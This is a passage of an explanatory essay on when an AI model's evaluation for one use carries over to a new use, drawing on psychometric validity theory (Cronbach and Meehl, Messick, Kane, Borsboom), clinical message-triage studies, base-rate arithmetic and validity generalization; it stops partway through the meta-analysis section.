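# Whether an AI evaluation for one use still holds when the model is repurposed

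## What does it mean for an evaluation to hold, and when is a use new?

An AI evaluation is a set of tests run on a model, together with an interpretation of the results. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, and hospitals, employers and public agencies use them to decide whether to buy it. Because a modern model can do many jobs, an organisation that has tested one for a particular job will often want to use it for another and rely on the old evaluation. Psychologists faced the same problem with aptitude and personality tests long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

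A use is a model in a given configuration applied to given people or inputs to inform a given decision. Repurposing means putting a model, or a score it produces, to a use other than the one it was evaluated for.

Measurement theorists use the word construct for an attribute of a model or a person that cannot be observed directly, such as reasoning ability or dangerousness. Nobody can measure a construct the way they can measure height, a comparison that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to the capabilities of language models. A criterion is an observable outcome that people want a score to predict, such as rearrest or job performance. People easily confuse the two, for example when they call a score that predicts rearrest a score of dangerousness. An arrest record reflects surveillance and detection as well as offending, as Mukundan, Gupta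 and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

### The result and the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. In its example, a model correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The 75% score is a measurement, and reading it as proficiency in competition algebra is an interpretation. The claim that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert goes far beyond that score. The claim that it will also do well on linear algebra questions from a textbook is much smaller, because the techniques overlap, so it needs less evidence.

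That model got 15 of those 20 problems right, and this stays true however the model is used later. But the 75% score may not support a claim about a later use, so asking whether an evaluation still holds means asking how well the score supports the claim. The technical term for this is validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation or use of a score, though some theorists define it differently. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a score too narrow to establish reasoning ability may still support a more modest claim. A new use therefore does not by itself make the old evidence useless.

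Generalizing a test result even to similar questions adds uncertainty. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. In NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement of their work on 22 language models, the margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy, and two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set. A new use usually requires generalizing beyond questions of the same kind.

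### The parts of a use that can change

Any part of a use can change while the model's parameters stay the same. The configuration is probably the easiest part to change without noticing. A language model that works as an agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that lets it plan, call tools and try again, so a score from one scaffold is evidence about the model and the scaffold together. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on the same set of general-assistant tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, on the harder of two levels, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect; counting those as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, and one of the scaffolds also had a different set of tools. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only about 6 points. The scaffold can also change how models rank.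 *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, and its measure ranges from 0.15 on one benchmark of web tasks to 0.85 on a different benchmark.

A change in the people or the inputs can do more damage. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested tools that flag hazards in patients' text messages. They used 41 scenarios scripted by physicians and 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81.5% of the hazards in the scripted set but 29.7% in the real one. GPT-5.5 caught 85.2% and 32.1%. The scripted set is small, but sampling error cannot plausibly explain drops of that size. The real messages were simpler and far more colloquial.

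The effect of one change can also depend on another. When Basu and colleagues gave the two models eight similar, labelled messages to consult for each new one, both caught every hazard in the scripted set. On the real messages, the same examples reduced the share of hazards caught to 21.8% for Claude and 26.1% for GPT-5.5. A clinic that tested the examples only on scripted messages would have missed this decline.

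The task can change while the output looks the same. Mukundan and colleagues describe an employer whose model forecasts how long people stay in a job. The employer treats a forecast of a short stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The forecast may be accurate, but people also leave because of working conditions or a better offer, and nobody has tested the model as a measure of diligence.

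A use also involves a decision and a threshold, the score above which somebody acts. For triage without a physician, Basu and colleagues required a tool to catch at least 80% of hazards and clear at least 80% of harmless messages, which no tool or combination of tools did. For triage in which a clinician reviews every flagged message, they required only that it catch at least 80% of hazards. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, with its threshold set to catch 85.5% of hazards, met this standard but produced 729 alerts per 1,000 messages. The results supported using the classifier for the second decision but not the first, although the classifier and messages were the same. The purpose of an evaluation also affects what it requires in model testing generally. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) contrasts evaluations that guide development, where speed and diagnostic detail matter most, with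 evaluations for deployment, where caution matters most.

The right threshold for raising a flag depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. One tool in the Medicaid study was a controller whose designers had penalised a missed hazard 25 times as heavily as a false alarm. At that ratio, flagging a message is worthwhile whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/(1 + 25), or about 4%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. In the mode that maximised its reward, the controller flagged 1,828 of the 2,000 messages. That may be tolerable where a miss can kill someone and a false alarm wastes a minute, but it makes the controller useless where the two mistakes are about equally bad.

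Lastly, a new use may give the people being scored a reason to behave differently. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people present themselves as more analytical when they believe an AI is assessing them, because they expect an AI to reward it. In one study, the average self-rating on a seven-point scale was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. These differences are modest, but a cut-off can magnify their effect. With a hypothetical cut-off requiring a score above 6, 27% of the participants would have been selected under AI assessment but not under human assessment. An employer who checked a questionnaire on people with nothing at stake would therefore have checked it on different answers from those applicants would give.

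### An invented example: from urgent messages to nurses' calls

Several things about a model's use can change at once. Imagine a clinic with a message line for patients who have symptoms. A language model marks each message urgent or not, and staff open the urgent ones first. Before switching it on, the clinic tested the model on past messages that doctors had labelled, and the results were good. A year later, the hospital that owns the clinic wants nurses to phone patients it has recently sent home, but they cannot phone everyone. Each of these patients already replies to a check-in text, so the hospital runs the model on the replies, and the nurses call the patients whose replies it marks urgent.

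| Part of the use | Flagging messages at the clinic | Choosing whom the nurses call |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The model sees one message | The model sees a reply and the discharge summary |
| People and inputs | Patients who write because something is wrong | Everyone who has gone home, answering a prompt |
| Task | Is this message urgent? | Would this patient benefit from a call? |
| Decision and threshold | Staff read flagged messages first, and the rest later | Nurses have a fixed number of calls a day; the rest get none |
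| Cost of errors | A miss delays urgent care; a false alarm costs a little staff time | A miss means no call; a false alarm uses up somebody else's call |
| Incentives | Patients want a quick answer | Patients may learn which words bring a call |

Leave most of these changes aside for a moment and consider only how common urgent cases are. Sensitivity is the probability that the model flags a case that really is urgent, and specificity the probability that it leaves a non-urgent case alone. Say that both are 0.90. The hospital's staff care about a third quantity, the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged case is urgent. It depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are urgent:

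$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{base rate})}$$

On the clinic's line, 30% of messages are urgent. Out of 1,000 messages, the model flags 270 of the 300 urgent ones and 70 of the 700 others, so 270 of 340 flags are right, or 79%. Among discharged patients, 2% of replies are urgent. Out of 1,000 replies, the model flags 18 of the 20 urgent ones and 98 of the 980 others, so 18 of 116 flags are right, or about 16%. In both settings the model misses 10% of the urgent messages and wrongly flags 10% of the others, but a nurse who learned at the clinic to treat a flag as probably right will now be wrong about five times out of six.

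By the same calculation, the absence of a flag is more reassuring for the discharged patients than at the clinic. About 0.2% of the discharged patients' unflagged messages are urgent (2 of 884), compared with 4.5% at the clinic (30 of 660).

The calculation is a favourable case because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population, and often they do not. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that tests make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, and that populations differ in how many borderline cases they contain. It gives the example of a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares hospital patients who clearly have an infection with orthopaedic patients, and finds sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another looks at the general population and finds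 72% and 92%. If a family doctor's patients have a 10% chance of infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the hospital study, but 50% of the time based on the general population study. Correcting the hospital figures for the base rate alone would not have revealed this difference.

The Medicaid messages offer a check on real data. Hazards made up 65.9% of the scripted scenarios and 8.2% of the real messages. The scores that Basu and colleagues published for Claude Opus 4.7 imply that it raised six false alarms on the 14 harmless scripted scenarios, a specificity of about 57%. If the scripted error rates had carried over, about 15% of its flags on the real messages would have been right, close to the actual 17%. But the model would also have missed about 31 of the 165 hazards, and it missed 116. Its sensitivity fell from about 81% to 30%, while its specificity rose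 to 87%. These changes largely offset each other in the share of flags that were right, the only one of these figures that staff who see only the flags could check.

Another problem with the nurses' calls is that urgency may be the wrong thing to look for, and adjusting error rates would not fix that. Du, Anada and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, followed 7,091 high-risk patients in British Columbia, some of whom a nurse tried to phone about 48 hours after discharge. Emergency visits in the following week were 28% lower in the group assigned to calls, while readmissions did not fall significantly. In 40% of completed calls, the nurse found at least one gap in the patient's understanding or follow-up care. A patient who has misread a prescription but feels fine will not write an urgent message. If 40% of the invented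 hospital's patients had such a gap and 2% sent urgent replies, even a perfect urgency detector could find at most one in twenty of the patients with a gap.

### Drift, and the same job at another site

Circumstances can change without the model being repurposed. Suppose the clinic keeps the model on its message line, but a new virus changes what urgent messages look like, or patients start having chatbots write for them. This is drift, where the use stays the same but the conditions around it change. Nobody decided on the change, so the clinic has to watch for it. But the original test still measures the right thing, and staff can repeat it on recent messages.

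Or suppose a sister clinic adopts the model for its own message line, with similar patients. A flag still leads to the same action there, and success still means catching urgent messages, so the test's design still applies, although its results may differ. Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that a single external validation (a test on data from outside the model's development) covers only one place, one period and one group of patients, and can't establish that the model will work elsewhere. The sister clinic therefore needs either its own test (local validation) or an argument for estimating its results from the first clinic's data (transport).

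For the nurses' calls, the hospital needs to measure a different outcome. If it repeated the old test by labeling a thousand check-in replies for urgency and found a sensitivity of 0.90, it still would not know whether its nurses were phoning the people whom a call would help.

The line between a new site and a new use is blurred, since people and inputs are part of a use. If most patients at the sister clinic write in another language, it would be odd to call the move only a change of site. A practical way to decide is to reread what the evaluators wrote about whom the model was for, what its output meant and what staff would do with it, and check whether that description still fits. If they wrote nothing down, the hospital has to reconstruct the original use before it can say how far the new one departs from it.

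## What is validated: the test, the score or the use?

Psychologists disagree about whether validity is a property of a test or something that people must establish again for each purpose. The field took decades to reach the second view, and some psychologists still reject it. A hospital that rereads its evaluators' notes before reusing a model also takes the second view, because it assumes that their evidence is tied to the use they had in mind.

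### From correlations to constructs

For the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists mostly judged a test by how well its scores correlated with a criterion. Lauwaert, in *On Validity* (2023), traces the practice to Karl Pearson's invention of the correlation coefficient in 1896. For example, an employer would give workers a dexterity test, record their output and compute the correlation. The psychologist J. P. Guilford stated the principle bluntly in 1946, writing that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates."

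On this view, a test has a separate validity for every criterion, so a new use simply requires a new correlation, and the old one is irrelevant. But a criterion such as supervisors' ratings may be no more trustworthy than the test, and checking it takes another criterion, which somebody must check in turn. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a psychologist who wonders whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid. The psychologist uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion, but the psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so it makes little sense to treat the ratings as the standard for judging the test.

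Their alternative was to ask what attribute, or construct, accounts for the scores. Suppose that scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. A psychologist might say that it measures proneness to anxiety, but it may instead measure academic ambition, with ambitious students sweating because they care about exams. Both explanations fit the correlation, but they lead to different predictions if the threat is a loss of money.

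More evidence can distinguish anxiety from ambition as the explanation. If test X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that relates a construct to other constructs and to what people can observe. Researchers validate a construct interpretation by deriving predictions from this network and checking whether they come true.

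This gave psychologists a reason to expect a test to work for a purpose that nobody had studied. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor often has to predict behaviour in situations where nobody knows how an anxiety test correlates with anything, and must rely on what psychologists know about anxiety in general. They also describe a questionnaire by the psychologist Edward Strong that compared a student's interests with those of people in various occupations and gave a separate score for each occupation. Most students with high engineering scores were in engineering careers 19 years later. That result is little evidence about the score for artists, whose interests may settle later in life. But if thirty of the scores had each predicted careers in the way Strong's theory implied, it would be overcritical to have no confidence in the thirty-first.

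Cronbach and Meehl concluded that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test answers can support one inference but not another. A user who rejects the developer's theory of the construct can't rely on the developer's validation and has to redo it.

The networks proved much harder to build than the 1955 paper suggested. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, reports a near-consensus that researchers in education and the social sciences have never found one of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described. Lauwaert recounts that Cronbach later called the full programme "pretentious" because it "reaches centuries into the future". Most constructs are backed by a few correlations and a plausible explanation, which is weaker support for a new use than a full network would provide.

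### Messick's definition and Standard 1.4

By the 1970s, textbooks listed three kinds of validity: content (whether the questions cover the subject), criterion and construct. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, thought this list let testers pick whichever kind was convenient. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1994), he calls the division "fragmented and incomplete" and treats all three as evidence for a single judgment. His 1989 definition, quoted in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990), describes validity as a judgment of how far evidence and theory support "the adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions based on test scores".

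The words "and actions" in Messick's definition matter most for repurposing. An employer who reads a low score as a lack of diligence has made an inference, and rejecting the applicant is an action. If the employer then uses the same inference to decide promotions, Guilford would ask for a new correlation, and Cronbach and Meehl might say the interpretation still stands. Under Messick's definition, evidence that the first action was valid does not establish that the new one is. Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as part of validity, which is the most disputed part of his theory.

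A version of this view became the professional rule in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three organisations publish it jointly: the American Psychological Association, AERA (the American Educational Research Association) and NCME (the National Council on Measurement in Education). Test developers, employers and schools treat the document as the main statement of good practice, though it is not law. Anyone can download the 1999 and 2014 editions from the publishers' *Open Access files*.

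Standard 1.4 covers repurposing. Under the 1999 wording, reproduced in the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003), anyone who uses a test in an unvalidated way must "justify the new use", with new evidence if necessary. Under the 2014 wording, anyone who interprets a score for a given use in an unvalidated way must justify "the new interpretation for that use", with a rationale and any new evidence needed.

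The committee made the same change elsewhere. In 1999, validity concerned the interpretations "entailed by proposed uses of tests", and in 2014, interpretations "for proposed uses of tests". *A validity-driven approach to the understanding of the personal and societal burden* reprints the 1999 text that required a rationale for each recommended "interpretation and use". In 2014, that phrase became an interpretation "for a given use".

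The text around the 2014 standard makes users responsible for the evidence whenever they propose an interpretation or a use that the developer has not supported. It gives the example that evidence for using a mathematics test to place students in courses does not show that the test is valid for deciding promotions or judging teachers. The same duty applies to a college that still reads an algebra score as a measure of algebra but uses it for a new decision, a case that the wording of the standard alone might seem to exempt. The two editions therefore impose much the same duty, though the older one puts it more plainly.

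Neither edition specifies how much evidence is enough. The 2014 comment on Standard 1.4 leaves that to professional judgment, informed by experience with similar uses and by the quality and relevance of existing data. The evidence may come from the place where the user will give the test, from earlier studies, or from statistical syntheses of many studies, as in validity generalization.

The three organisations are revising the document again. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* announced the committee in June 2024. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents asked for coverage of AI, machine learning and automation. AERA and NCME held sessions at a 2026 meeting to collect members' views, and one session presented major proposed changes to the chapters on workplace, educational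 and psychological testing. The committee was still working from the 2014 edition then, so the 2014 wording of Standard 1.4 remained in force.

### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, counted 16 standards about criterion-related evidence among the 25 validity standards in the 1985 edition. He saw that a tester could learn from the standards how to run a study but not which study to run, and would be tempted to collect whatever evidence was easiest to get. Kane proposed writing down the reasoning that leads from a score to a decision, then looking for evidence on the steps most likely to fail.

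Kane calls the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from test results to a decision the interpretive argument, and the case for believing it the validity argument. People often use "validity argument" for both the reasoning and the evidence for it. The developer first sets out the reasoning in enough detail to expose its assumptions, and changes the test or the interpretation where the two don't fit. Somebody then tries to refute the reasoning with data. Kane expected problems to come from assumptions, especially unstated ones, because errors of logic are easier to spot.

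The 1990 report discusses several kinds of inference, including generalization, extrapolation and decision. In later work, Kane adds a scoring step at the beginning, which gives the four-link chain that most people now associate with him. He also borrows three terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A warrant is the general rule that permits an inference, backing is the evidence for that rule, and a rebuttal is a circumstance in which the rule fails.

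Kane illustrates the approach with a college that uses an algebra test to place new students. Those who score at or above a cut-off take calculus, and the rest take a remedial algebra course first. The table sets out such a chain with invented backing and rebuttals.

| Link | Warrant | Backing | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a score | The answer key is right, and markers apply it consistently | Mathematicians check the key; a second marker rescores a sample | One question has two defensible answers |
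| Generalization: from this score to the score expected on similar tests | The questions, the day and the marker are fair samples of those the college could have used | Students score about the same on another version a week later | The student was ill that day |
| Extrapolation: from test performance to algebra in calculus | Someone who can answer the questions can use the same skills inside a calculus problem | Higher scorers do better in calculus; calculus problems turn out to need the same skills | A student who knows the algebra reads English slowly |
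| Decision: from algebra skill to a course | Students below the cut-off do better if they take the remedial course first; those above it do not need it | A trial assigns students near the cut-off to one course or the other | The remedial course teaches very little |

Generalization is easy to overlook because people usually leave it implicit. They say that John got 60 on the placement test, not that he got 60 on May 6 in auditorium B with Professor Jones marking. By leaving out these details, they assume that the date, room and marker did not matter. Kane admits that no sharp line separates generalization from extrapolation, since test questions are rarely a true random sample of anything.

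In the decision link, the college also assumes that preventing failures in calculus is worth the cost of a second course, and that redesigning the calculus course to suit everyone would be a worse solution. These assumptions are partly a matter of values, so a correlation between the test and calculus grades could not establish them. The 2014 *Standards* make the related point that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not reduce the need for evidence on the others.

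Kane's rule is that more ambitious claims need more support. Hathcoat gives the example of 20 questions on statistical hypothesis testing. If we treat the scores as a sign of achievement in one course, it may be enough to compare the questions with the course's objectives and estimate how well the scores generalize to similar questions. A more ambitious interpretation of the same scores needs much stronger evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues apply the same rule to claims about AI.

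An awkward side effect of the rule is that a developer can make validation easier by claiming less. In a test manual, the developer might claim only to measure "performance on these algebra topics", while every college that buys the test reads the scores as readiness for university mathematics. The developer's argument for that claim could be sound, but it would not cover the decisions that colleges actually make with the scores.

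### The algebra test gets two new jobs

Suppose the college's tutoring centre has 20 free places for calculus students and gives them to those with the lowest placement scores. The scoring and generalization links are unaffected, because these are the same answers from the same students on the same day. The extrapolation link also largely holds, because it already connected the test to the algebra used in calculus, but the centre should check that scores still predict difficulty among students who passed the cut-off.

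The change removes the evidence for the decision link. The placement evidence compared taking calculus now with taking a remedial course first. The centre needs a comparison of calculus with and without tutoring, which nobody has made. Suppose students just above the cut-off pass calculus 50% of the time without tutoring and 55% with it, because an hour a week is too little to fill their gaps, while students a few points higher go from 65% to 85%. Giving all 20 places to the lowest scorers would produce one extra pass, and giving them to the slightly better students would produce four. The test would have correctly identified the students most likely to fail, but tutoring would help the slightly better students more.

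Now suppose the local school district asks for the same scores, averages them by the high-school teacher each student had, and pays bonuses to the teachers with the best averages. Scoring still holds for the moment, but generalization does not, because the district is now generalizing about teachers. If each teacher has eight former students at the college and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a teacher's average has a standard error of about 3.5 points (10 divided by the square root of 8). This error comes from chance differences in which students those are, and it would remain even if the test measured every student perfectly. Students who go to this college may also differ from the rest of the teacher's class.

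The extrapolation from what students know to what the teacher contributed is new. A teacher whose students arrived knowing more algebra will look better because of it. The placement studies provide no evidence for the decision link, that bonuses paid on this basis will improve teaching.

Even the links that survived may not last. Once money depends on the averages, teachers have a reason to drill students on the college's test. According to a distinction Cronbach and Meehl cite, the test still measures pupils' abilities if coaching improves those abilities along with the scores, but it becomes a poor measure of them if coaching improves only the scores. A new use can therefore weaken a link that people had good reason to call intact when the use began, and checking the chain only once, before the first bonuses, would miss this.

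Kane later wrote in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that rejecting a use of a score does not necessarily invalidate the interpretation it relies on, and that validating the interpretation does not validate the use. The tutoring centre's plan may therefore be bad even if the score is an excellent measure of algebra.

### Borsboom's objection

Perhaps "valid" should mean only that the score is a good measure of algebra, whatever the tutoring centre does with it. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this account, validity is a property of the test and does not depend on whether anyone has collected evidence or whether a decision based on the score is wise.

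A thermometer shows the appeal of the idea. Temperature exists, and changes in it make the liquid rise and fall. Thermometers measured temperature before anyone had a good theory of heat, and they measure it whether the reader is brewing beer or deciding whether to close a school. It would be strange to call a thermometer less valid because the school's closure policy was foolish.

The causal condition also removes an absurdity in Guilford's definition. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, so Guilford's definition makes shoe size a valid test of vocabulary. Borsboom's definition excludes it because a larger vocabulary does not cause larger feet. The correlation would be of little use among children of the same age. Because a correlation without a direct cause can disappear when the population changes, there is good reason to consider what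 causes a score before applying it to a new group.

In a related paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh separate four questions that writers on validity tend to confuse: what it means for a test to be valid, how anyone can know that it is, how to investigate it, and when and how people should use the scores. They address only the first question. They object that the mainstream theory has grown to cover the other three without clearly answering this basic one.

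The definition also has drawbacks. It is very hard to meet for most of what psychologists measure, since researchers still argue about whether there is any single thing called conscientiousness or critical thinking. Hathcoat notes that it also makes validity all or nothing, whereas the mainstream view treats validity as a matter of degree.

The all-or-nothing verdict causes difficulties when a test moves to a new population. Suppose the algebra test consists of word problems, so that both algebra and reading affect the score. Among the college's own students, differences in algebra produce a standard deviation of 8 points and differences in reading produce one of 2. If the two are independent, algebra accounts for 94% of the variance (64 out of 68). At another college, where many students are still learning English, differences in reading also produce a standard deviation of 8 points, so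 algebra accounts for only half of the variance. Both skills cause variation in the scores at both colleges. By the definition, the test is therefore valid for measuring either skill at either college, but a dean deciding whether to adopt it needs to know the percentages.

Cronbach and Meehl had asked for that kind of figure. In one of their examples, a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, so if creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. The test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that takes some creativity, which suggests that at least 36% of the variance is due to creativity. The share due to creativity is then between 36% and 84%. The range is wide and its lower limit is tentative, but it is more useful to a buyer than being told only that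 the test is valid. A supporter of Borsboom's definition can reply that such figures describe how well a test measures, not whether it measures at all. That is a fair reply, but the word "valid" then doesn't cover most of what the dean wants to know.

### What each view implies for a repurposed model

In the invented clinic from earlier, a model flags patients' messages as urgent. The manager decides to use the model's weekly count of flags to work out how many nurses to put on duty. The model, the patients and the messages have not changed.

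Guilford would ask how strongly the number of flags correlates with the nurses' workload. On Kane's account, the links from a message to a judgment of urgency still hold, but the link from that judgment to a staffing decision is new. Borsboom and colleagues would say that if urgency causes the flags, the model still measures urgency, and that how to staff the clinic is a separate question. In this case, the measurement still holds after the change of use, but the staffing decision needs new justification.

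The new use needs new grounds even though the measurement is the same. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, the model flags 340 of every 1,000 messages when 300 are urgent. In a quiet week, when only 100 are urgent, it correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, for a total of 180. Urgent messages have fallen by two-thirds, but flags have fallen by less than half. This hardly matters to staff who use the flags to decide what to open first, but a manager who uses them to set the rota will have too many nurses on duty in quiet weeks.

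Borsboom's account does not imply, however, that a measurement remains valid through every change of use, and some changes do make it invalid. A fever thermometer works under a tongue but not in an oven, because outside a narrow range its reading no longer follows the temperature. Basu and colleagues found a similar problem when they moved language models from scripted messages to real ones. The models caught a far smaller share of the hazards in the real messages, so the connection between hazard and flag had become much weaker. Someone who follows Borsboom has to re-examine the causal claim whenever the people, the inputs or the configuration change, which is much the same work as Kane requires for the scoring, generalization and extrapolation links.

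A new use can also affect the scores themselves by changing people's incentives. If an employer starts hiring with a questionnaire that people once filled in for research, applicants may adjust their answers, as participants did for an AI assessor in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues. Some of the differences between scores will then come from differences in how far people adjust, even though the questions are the same. So the fact that only the use of the scores has changed does not show that the measurement is still valid, at least when the people being scored know about the change and can respond to it.

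Kane and Borsboom would find the same fault when the interpretation changes. In Mukundan and colleagues' example, an employer reads forecasts of job tenure as a measure of diligence. Kane would want backing for the new extrapolation, and Borsboom would want to know whether differences in diligence cause the differences in the forecasts. An accurate forecast of tenure is not evidence against either objection.

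Many of the models that organisations repurpose only make forecasts. A model that predicts hospital readmission from billing records may not measure any attribute of the patient, and its developers may never have claimed that it did. If it doesn't, it has no validity in Borsboom's sense to carry over to a new use. The old evaluation shows only that the model's predictions correlate with one criterion. If the new decision depends on a different criterion, the user needs new data to show that the predictions correlate with that one too, as Guilford's definition requires.

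For general-purpose models, it is uncertain which attribute a score reflects. When one language model outscores another on a set of mathematics problems, it may have better general reasoning, more practice on very similar problems, or a scaffold that lets it check its answers. These explanations fit the score equally well but lead to different expectations for a new job, as anxiety and ambition did for the students with sweating palms. A buyer who only wants the model to solve more problems of the same kind doesn't need to know which is right, but one who wants to use it for something else needs at least a rough idea of what produced the score.

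### How much of the dispute is about words

Much of the disagreement between Kane and Borsboom disappears if they avoid the word "valid", because Borsboom and colleagues are defining a term while Kane is explaining how to check a claim. Kane could say that the algebra score is a well-supported measure of algebra skill but that the plan to use it for tutoring is not well supported. Borsboom could say that differences in algebra skill cause differences in the scores and that nobody knows whether the tutoring plan will work. Both would ask the tutoring centre to collect the same data.

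The two sides partly agree about whether attributes are real. Hathcoat quotes Messick as saying that constructs are fallible attempts to describe traits that exist independently of them, and also that some useful constructs correspond to nothing in reality. Borsboom would accept the first claim but not the second.

Some of the disagreement is substantive. Suppose a hospital's trial finds that phoning the patients a model flags reduces emergency visits, but nobody knows what the flags respond to. Kane could regard the decision to phone them as well supported. Borsboom and colleagues could agree that the hospital should go ahead, but deny that the model is a valid measure of anything. This difference doesn't affect the phone calls, but it would matter if the hospital then wanted to use the flags to choose patients for home visits. Without knowing what the flags respond to, the hospital would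 have little basis for guessing whether home visits would help the same people. Kane's approach can handle this by adding an explanation to the chain as another claim that needs support. Borsboom would ask for a causal explanation first, which is probably the better habit for anyone who expects to repurpose a model more than once.

The choice of word also has practical effects. If validity belongs to the test, a vendor can truthfully describe a model as a valid measure of urgency, and a hospital administrator may take this as approval for any decision involving urgency. The 2014 *Standards* guard against this by calling the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Standard 1.4 depends on the same usage. If "valid" meant only what Borsboom and colleagues say it means, a college could put a valid algebra test to a new use without that use counting as unvalidated, and the duty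 to justify the tutoring plan would have to come from another rule.

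## When can results from old uses stand in for a test of the new one?

Test users can sometimes justify a new use of a test with results from other people's studies. The 2014 *Standards* accept statistical syntheses of earlier studies as one source of evidence, and personnel psychologists have used this approach, called validity generalization, since the late 1970s. They use meta-analysis to pool results from settings that have been studied, then predict how well a test will work in a new setting. In the 1980s the US Employment Service used the method to extend an aptitude test from about 500 jobs to some 12,000. An expert committee then examined whether the evidence justified the extension.

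### Why employers tested job by job

The evidence for a hiring test is usually one number, the correlation between people's scores and a criterion such as their supervisors' ratings. Personnel psychologists call this a validity coefficient. It is 0 if scores and ratings have no linear relationship, and 1 if they have a perfect positive one.

For more than 50 years, most of these psychologists believed that the coefficient depended on the workplace. A clerical test might have a coefficient of 0.35 at one insurance company and 0.05 at another, though the clerks did the same work. Psychologists attributed this to unspecified differences between the workplaces and called it situational specificity. On this view, every employer needed its own study, even if the test had already worked well for the same job elsewhere.

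In 1977, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter suggested another explanation. Most of the studies were small, so their results would have varied a good deal by chance. Schmidt and Hunter hypothesised that if researchers could remove every statistical and clerical flaw from studies of cognitive tests, the results might not vary between workplaces at all.

The amount of variation to expect from chance alone follows from a standard formula, in which ρ is the true correlation and N is the number of workers in a study:

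$$\text{sampling-error variance} = \frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{N-1}$$

Suppose the true correlation is 0.20 in every workplace and each employer tests 75 workers. The variance is (1 − 0.04)² / 74, or about 0.0125, so the standard deviation is about 0.11. About 95% of employers would find a correlation between −0.02 and 0.42, and about 60% would find no statistically significant correlation at the usual 5% level. Anyone comparing their reports would conclude that the test works at some companies and fails at others, even though it works equally well at all of them.

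Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, point out that if situational specificity is right, and differences between workplaces cause the variation in results, repeated studies in a single workplace should agree. Two studies in the 1980s instead found that results within one workplace varied about as much as results from different workplaces usually do, and that sampling error accounted for all of the variation within the workplace.

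The Employment Service's records fit this explanation. Across 755 studies of its test, correlations for the cognitive score ranged from below −0.20 to above 0.70, and only 52% were between 0.11 and 0.30. That share was 85% among the 33 studies with more than 300 workers.

### How the method works

The analyst first averages the correlations from all the studies, giving more weight to the larger ones, and measures how much they vary. The analyst then subtracts the variance that sampling error would produce. The formula for that variance requires the true correlation, which is unknown, so early meta-analyses used each study's own result instead. Schmidt and colleagues explain that the resulting errors do not cancel. If the true correlation is 0.20, a study that finds 0.40 will understate its sampling variance by 23%, but one that finds 0 will overstate it by only 9%. The analyst therefore subtracts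 too little and overestimates the real variation between studies. Using the average correlation for every study largely solves the problem.

In the newer studies of the Employment Service's test, the cognitive score's correlations averaged 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.13 (a variance of 0.0169). Sampling error accounted for about 0.0120 of that variance, leaving 0.0049, or a corrected standard deviation of 0.07.

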